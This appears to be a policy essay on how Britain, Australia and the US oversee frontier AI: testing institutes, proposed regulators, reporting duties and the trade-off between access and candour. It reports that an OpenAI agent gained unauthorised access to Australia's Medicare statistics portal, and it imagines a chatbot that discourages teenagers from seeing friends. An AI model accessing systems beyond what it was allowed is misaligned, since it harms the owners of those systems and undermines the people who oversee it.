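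In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Ros Taylor (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute may lose access to a developer's next model if it publicly criticises that developer, but if it never criticises developers publicly, the public has no way of knowing when its advice has failed.

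### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026. MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. They heard from UK AISI and senior officials last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November.

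The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the law on frontier AI. The table lists each gap and what the institute can do about it under its present status.

| Gap found by the committee | What UK AISI can do now |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or level of risk | Supply evidence; ministers and Parliament have to choose |
| No legal power to get access to models | Ask the developer |
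| No independent check on companies' safety claims | Check them if the company agrees |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Advise on what the company chooses to show it |
| No duty to produce evidence of safety before release | Ask for the evidence |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Learn of those that companies mention |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Persuade |
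| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Test beforehand if invited, or afterwards like anybody else |
| Poor liability and redress for people harmed | Nothing |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

More money for the institute would help with the third gap and perhaps the first. The others need legislation, and the last two would need it even if Britain already had a frontier regulator.

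The committee proposed keeping UK AISI as an adviser and creating a separate regulator with the power to pause or stop a model. It wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that had made the institute's work possible, and it insisted that decisions about which risks society accepts belong to a government answerable to Parliament. The plan falls between those of the Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI because it adds a regulator now but does not turn UK AISI into one.

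A power to stop a model would have less effect in Britain than in the United States. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep an unsafe model off the British market and make access to that market conditional on how a company trains and contains its models abroad. It could not halt a training run in San Francisco. If the company refused the conditions, Britain would lose access to its model and the training would continue. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and is taking evidence on what Britain can do towards one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

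Jonathan Reynolds's warning about losing access to the newest models is the strongest reply to the committee so far. The risk is real, but it depends on what the law requires. A developer that already shows its models to UK AISI would lose very little if the law required it to do so. It would have far more reason to stay away if a regulator could delay every release for months. That is a good argument for reserving the power to block releases for severe cases and setting short deadlines for decisions.

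### Australia's change of course

Australia's government started from the position Britain still holds. Its National AI Plan left AI with existing regulators, advised by the new Australian AI Safety Institute, and made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to the harms it causes.

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, first publicly moved away from that position in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at Sydney University in July 2026. He cited Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as proof that Australia does best when it builds for itself. On 15 July an Office of AI opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to "design and legislate" an Australian AI standard. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the standard was to set energy and water requirements for large data centres and protect the copyright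 of Australian creators.

At that stage the government still divided most of the safety work among ministers. A joint ministerial statement that month, published by the Attorney-General's Department, assigned the review of consumer law to one minister and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies to another. It also reported that the Australian institute had begun safety tests of frontier systems and alignment research with the national science agency, CSIRO, and had finished a project on the risks of several AI agents acting together.

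Ministers did not yet know that on 18 June an AI agent developed by OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public government portal. OpenAI did not inform the government until September. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that this had taken too long, and the company apologised for both the breach and its response.

Albanese considered the direct consequences minor, but the incident weakened the case that an adviser was enough. The Australian institute was testing frontier systems during the same weeks that the government was unaware of what one had done to its own website, and nobody was required to tell it. It is also unclear whether anyone broke Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026), an Associated Press story. More skill at the institute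 would not have solved either problem.

The government ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* gave its subject as the government's own arrangements for "an AI-driven cyber incident". On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report. Albanese cited national security as the reason. One recommendation was to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence would address a problem in the Medicare case, in which prosecutors would struggle to find a person who meant to break in.

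On the same day Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI and six legal duties for any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Between them, ABC News and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describe duties of the following kinds:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of developing and deploying a model;
- identify and manage serious risks;
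- tell the government rapidly about incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions;
- let third parties evaluate models;
- keep disclosing the company's safety and security framework.

The duty to report is most clearly connected to the Medicare breach. It would have made the wait of nearly three months illegal and subject to a penalty. A company can report only what it has noticed, so the duty works best alongside the security controls, which should help the company notice sooner. It is harder to say whether an evaluation before release would have caught the problem. A tester can check whether a model is able to break into a website, but that is different from predicting that it would do so in June.

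### Who would do what in Australia

The planned division of labour resembles the one the British committee proposed eight days later. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, would independently assess models. The new regulator would penalise companies that break their safety duties, fail to report incidents quickly or refuse to allow independent checks. The institute would therefore remain an adviser without powers of its own, but developers could no longer refuse its assessments without penalty.

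The institute will need more people for its new job, and they are hard to find. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set skill requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" UK AISI needed nearly three years, special recruitment rules and a large budget to build its team. If the Australian institute cannot do something similar, the regulator will have the power to demand tests that nobody in government can run properly. The regulator might then accept tests by private firms that the developers pay, which would create the same conflict of interest as with the credit-rating agencies.

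The regulator's relationship with eSafety is less settled. ABC News mentions eSafety only as an earlier Australian first. The announcement concerns developers of the most advanced models, whereas eSafety oversees services and their effects on users. The two remits barely overlap on paper, but several frontier developers also run popular chatbots, and the Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed a fortnight after the announcement, covers chatbots that encourage children to depend on them.

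If an update made a popular chatbot start to discourage lonely teenagers from seeing their friends, eSafety would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent a foreseeable harm. If the company had not intended the behaviour, the AI regulator would ask why the company had not reported a misaligned model. Both regulators would want the same test results, and a fix that satisfied one might not satisfy the other. The simplest solution would be to let eSafety lead on harm to users and the AI regulator lead on the model, and to require them by law to share evidence with each other. The new AI regulator could also join Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum.

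Reports differ on when the law will arrive. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing a bill. Eleven days later, Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, gave early 2027 as the expected time, under a headline that wrongly described the law as already passed. Early 2027 is best treated as a hope, particularly because the government has yet to decide how large the penalties will be. eSafety's experience suggests that a hostile developer could then spend years litigating whom the law covers, starting with the meaning of "frontier".

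Australia's experience is evidence that a government can quickly lose confidence in advice alone, but not yet that a regulator works better.

### Powers without a regulator

Britain and the United States responded to the events of 2026 by strengthening the government's hand without creating a regulator.

The British government used its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was mainly about protecting essential services and already covered data centres. In May the minister who praised UK AISI's access was also asked about amending the bill to deal with AI's hacking abilities, and promised only to keep it under review. The amendment of 19 October followed the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare.

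One critic reads the new clause as giving ministers a broad right to inspect and test. If that reading is correct, the bill would fill two of the ten gaps the business committee identified, on access and incident reporting, and UK AISI would be the obvious body to carry out the tests. The institute would remain an adviser, but developers would know that ministers could order them to comply with its requests. That might be enough to get the institute more time with a model, and ministers might seldom need to use the power.

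The drawback is that the power would belong to ministers, who also court the same companies for investment, data centres and government contracts. A minister about to announce a new laboratory in Manchester has a reason not to order an embarrassing inspection that week. A regulator with its own statute would find it easier to give the order. The bill would also do nothing to settle cases where the institute finds a serious fault and the developer disagrees. A month after the amendment, the business committee, which is checking the bill against its evidence, still listed the power to halt deployment as missing from the bill.

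In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept testing voluntary, as it is at UK AISI, but a company risks much more by refusing the American government. The government is a large customer, controls exports of advanced chips and has many other ways to put pressure on a company based in the country. That explains how a request can come to look like licensing within a few months.

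American experience is therefore poor evidence that voluntary testing would be enough for Britain, which can ask companies to take part but lacks the American government's leverage over them. The American testing framework is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a pass or whether officials have ever asked a company to wait. A published law would at least let a developer appeal and let Congress see how officials were using their power.

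The order could also affect Britain directly. If every leading American developer sets aside 30 days before each release for the US government, UK AISI can run its own tests during the same period. But the institute would not control the process, and American officials might not want a foreign government to study a model's hacking abilities before they had finished.

### Does keeping the tester weak keep developers candid?

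Defenders of the present arrangement have a serious reply, which the Tony Blair Institute made in 2024. It argued that a developer's engineers know best where their model is likely to fail, and that they will tell a trusted outsider about a problem they only half understand, or hand over a version without safeguards, if nothing bad can follow. If the outsider could impose fines, the company's lawyers would join the meetings and the engineers would answer only the questions they were asked. The tester would then have a legal right to documents but would no longer learn from the engineers which ones mattered.

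This is plausible, and UK AISI's growing access is consistent with it. In evidence to the human rights committee, Narayan described the institute as central to the government's approach. He named public-sector expertise as the first building block of public trust and acting quickly when things go wrong as the second (UK Parliament). With frontier models, that expertise depends on developers' goodwill, and there is hardly any law to support quick action.

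UK AISI can neither punish companies nor insist on seeing their models, and the argument also treats these two limits as one. They can be separated, as they are in British aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority decides whether an airline keeps its licence. The investigators do not assign blame, which encourages pilots and mechanics to talk. Yet they have legal powers to enter premises, take evidence and question witnesses, and an airline cannot refuse them the flight recorder even if relations are poor. UK AISI could have a similar legal right to see models without issuing fines.

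The comparison with air accident investigators is imperfect because they usually arrive after a crash, when the airline has already suffered most of the damage. UK AISI tests models before launch, and its findings might harm the developer by delaying the launch. Developers therefore have more reason to be guarded with a tester whose reports go to a regulator, and making the tester a separate body would not reassure them if it promptly passed on every finding.

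Rules on what UK AISI must tell the regulator could preserve some of developers' candour. Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software commonly tell the company first and give it a deadline, often 90 days, before they publish. UK AISI could similarly keep ordinary weaknesses private while the developer fixes them. It would have to report severe dangers to the regulator at once, such as a model that gives real help with a biological weapon and whose safeguards fail. Engineers could then discuss most problems freely and would know in advance which ones UK AISI had to report.

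The Medicare breach also counts against the idea that developers are open as long as they have no regulator to fear. In June 2026 Australia had no regulator for frontier AI, only a friendly institute with no power to punish, yet OpenAI did not tell the government until September. One incident does not prove much, and the company may have feared prosecution or bad publicity more than any regulator. But companies have those fears with or without a regulator, so they limit how much openness a government can gain by not having one.

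A better test has begun in Brussels, where the AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the rules. If developers give the AI Office only what it formally demands but continue to show UK AISI unreleased models voluntarily, that will be real evidence for separating the two roles. If both offices see much the same things, combining the roles probably makes developers only slightly less candid. The comparison will take a few years and will remain imperfect, because companies have other reasons to prefer one government to another.

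Separation also has drawbacks. A frontier regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen companies, and paying for a second body to do so looks extravagant when specialists are so scarce. The regulator would still need some engineers of its own to judge the institute's reports rather than simply approve them. If the institute grew too close to the developers, the regulator would be slow to find out. ControlAI suggests merging the two, which would avoid the duplication, but the business committee replies that a merger would put at risk the cooperation and staff Britain already has. On present evidence, separation is the safer choice for Britain, because its influence over American companies rests mainly on the quality of its testers. The case is weaker for a country without such an institute.

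Under either design, somebody must decide how dangerous a model has to be before the regulator steps in. The business committee put the lack of such a threshold first on its list. Rough notes that researchers still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, so tests alone cannot set the threshold. Without a legal threshold, UK AISI's staff would have to decide case by case whether to report a company while hoping for access to its next model.
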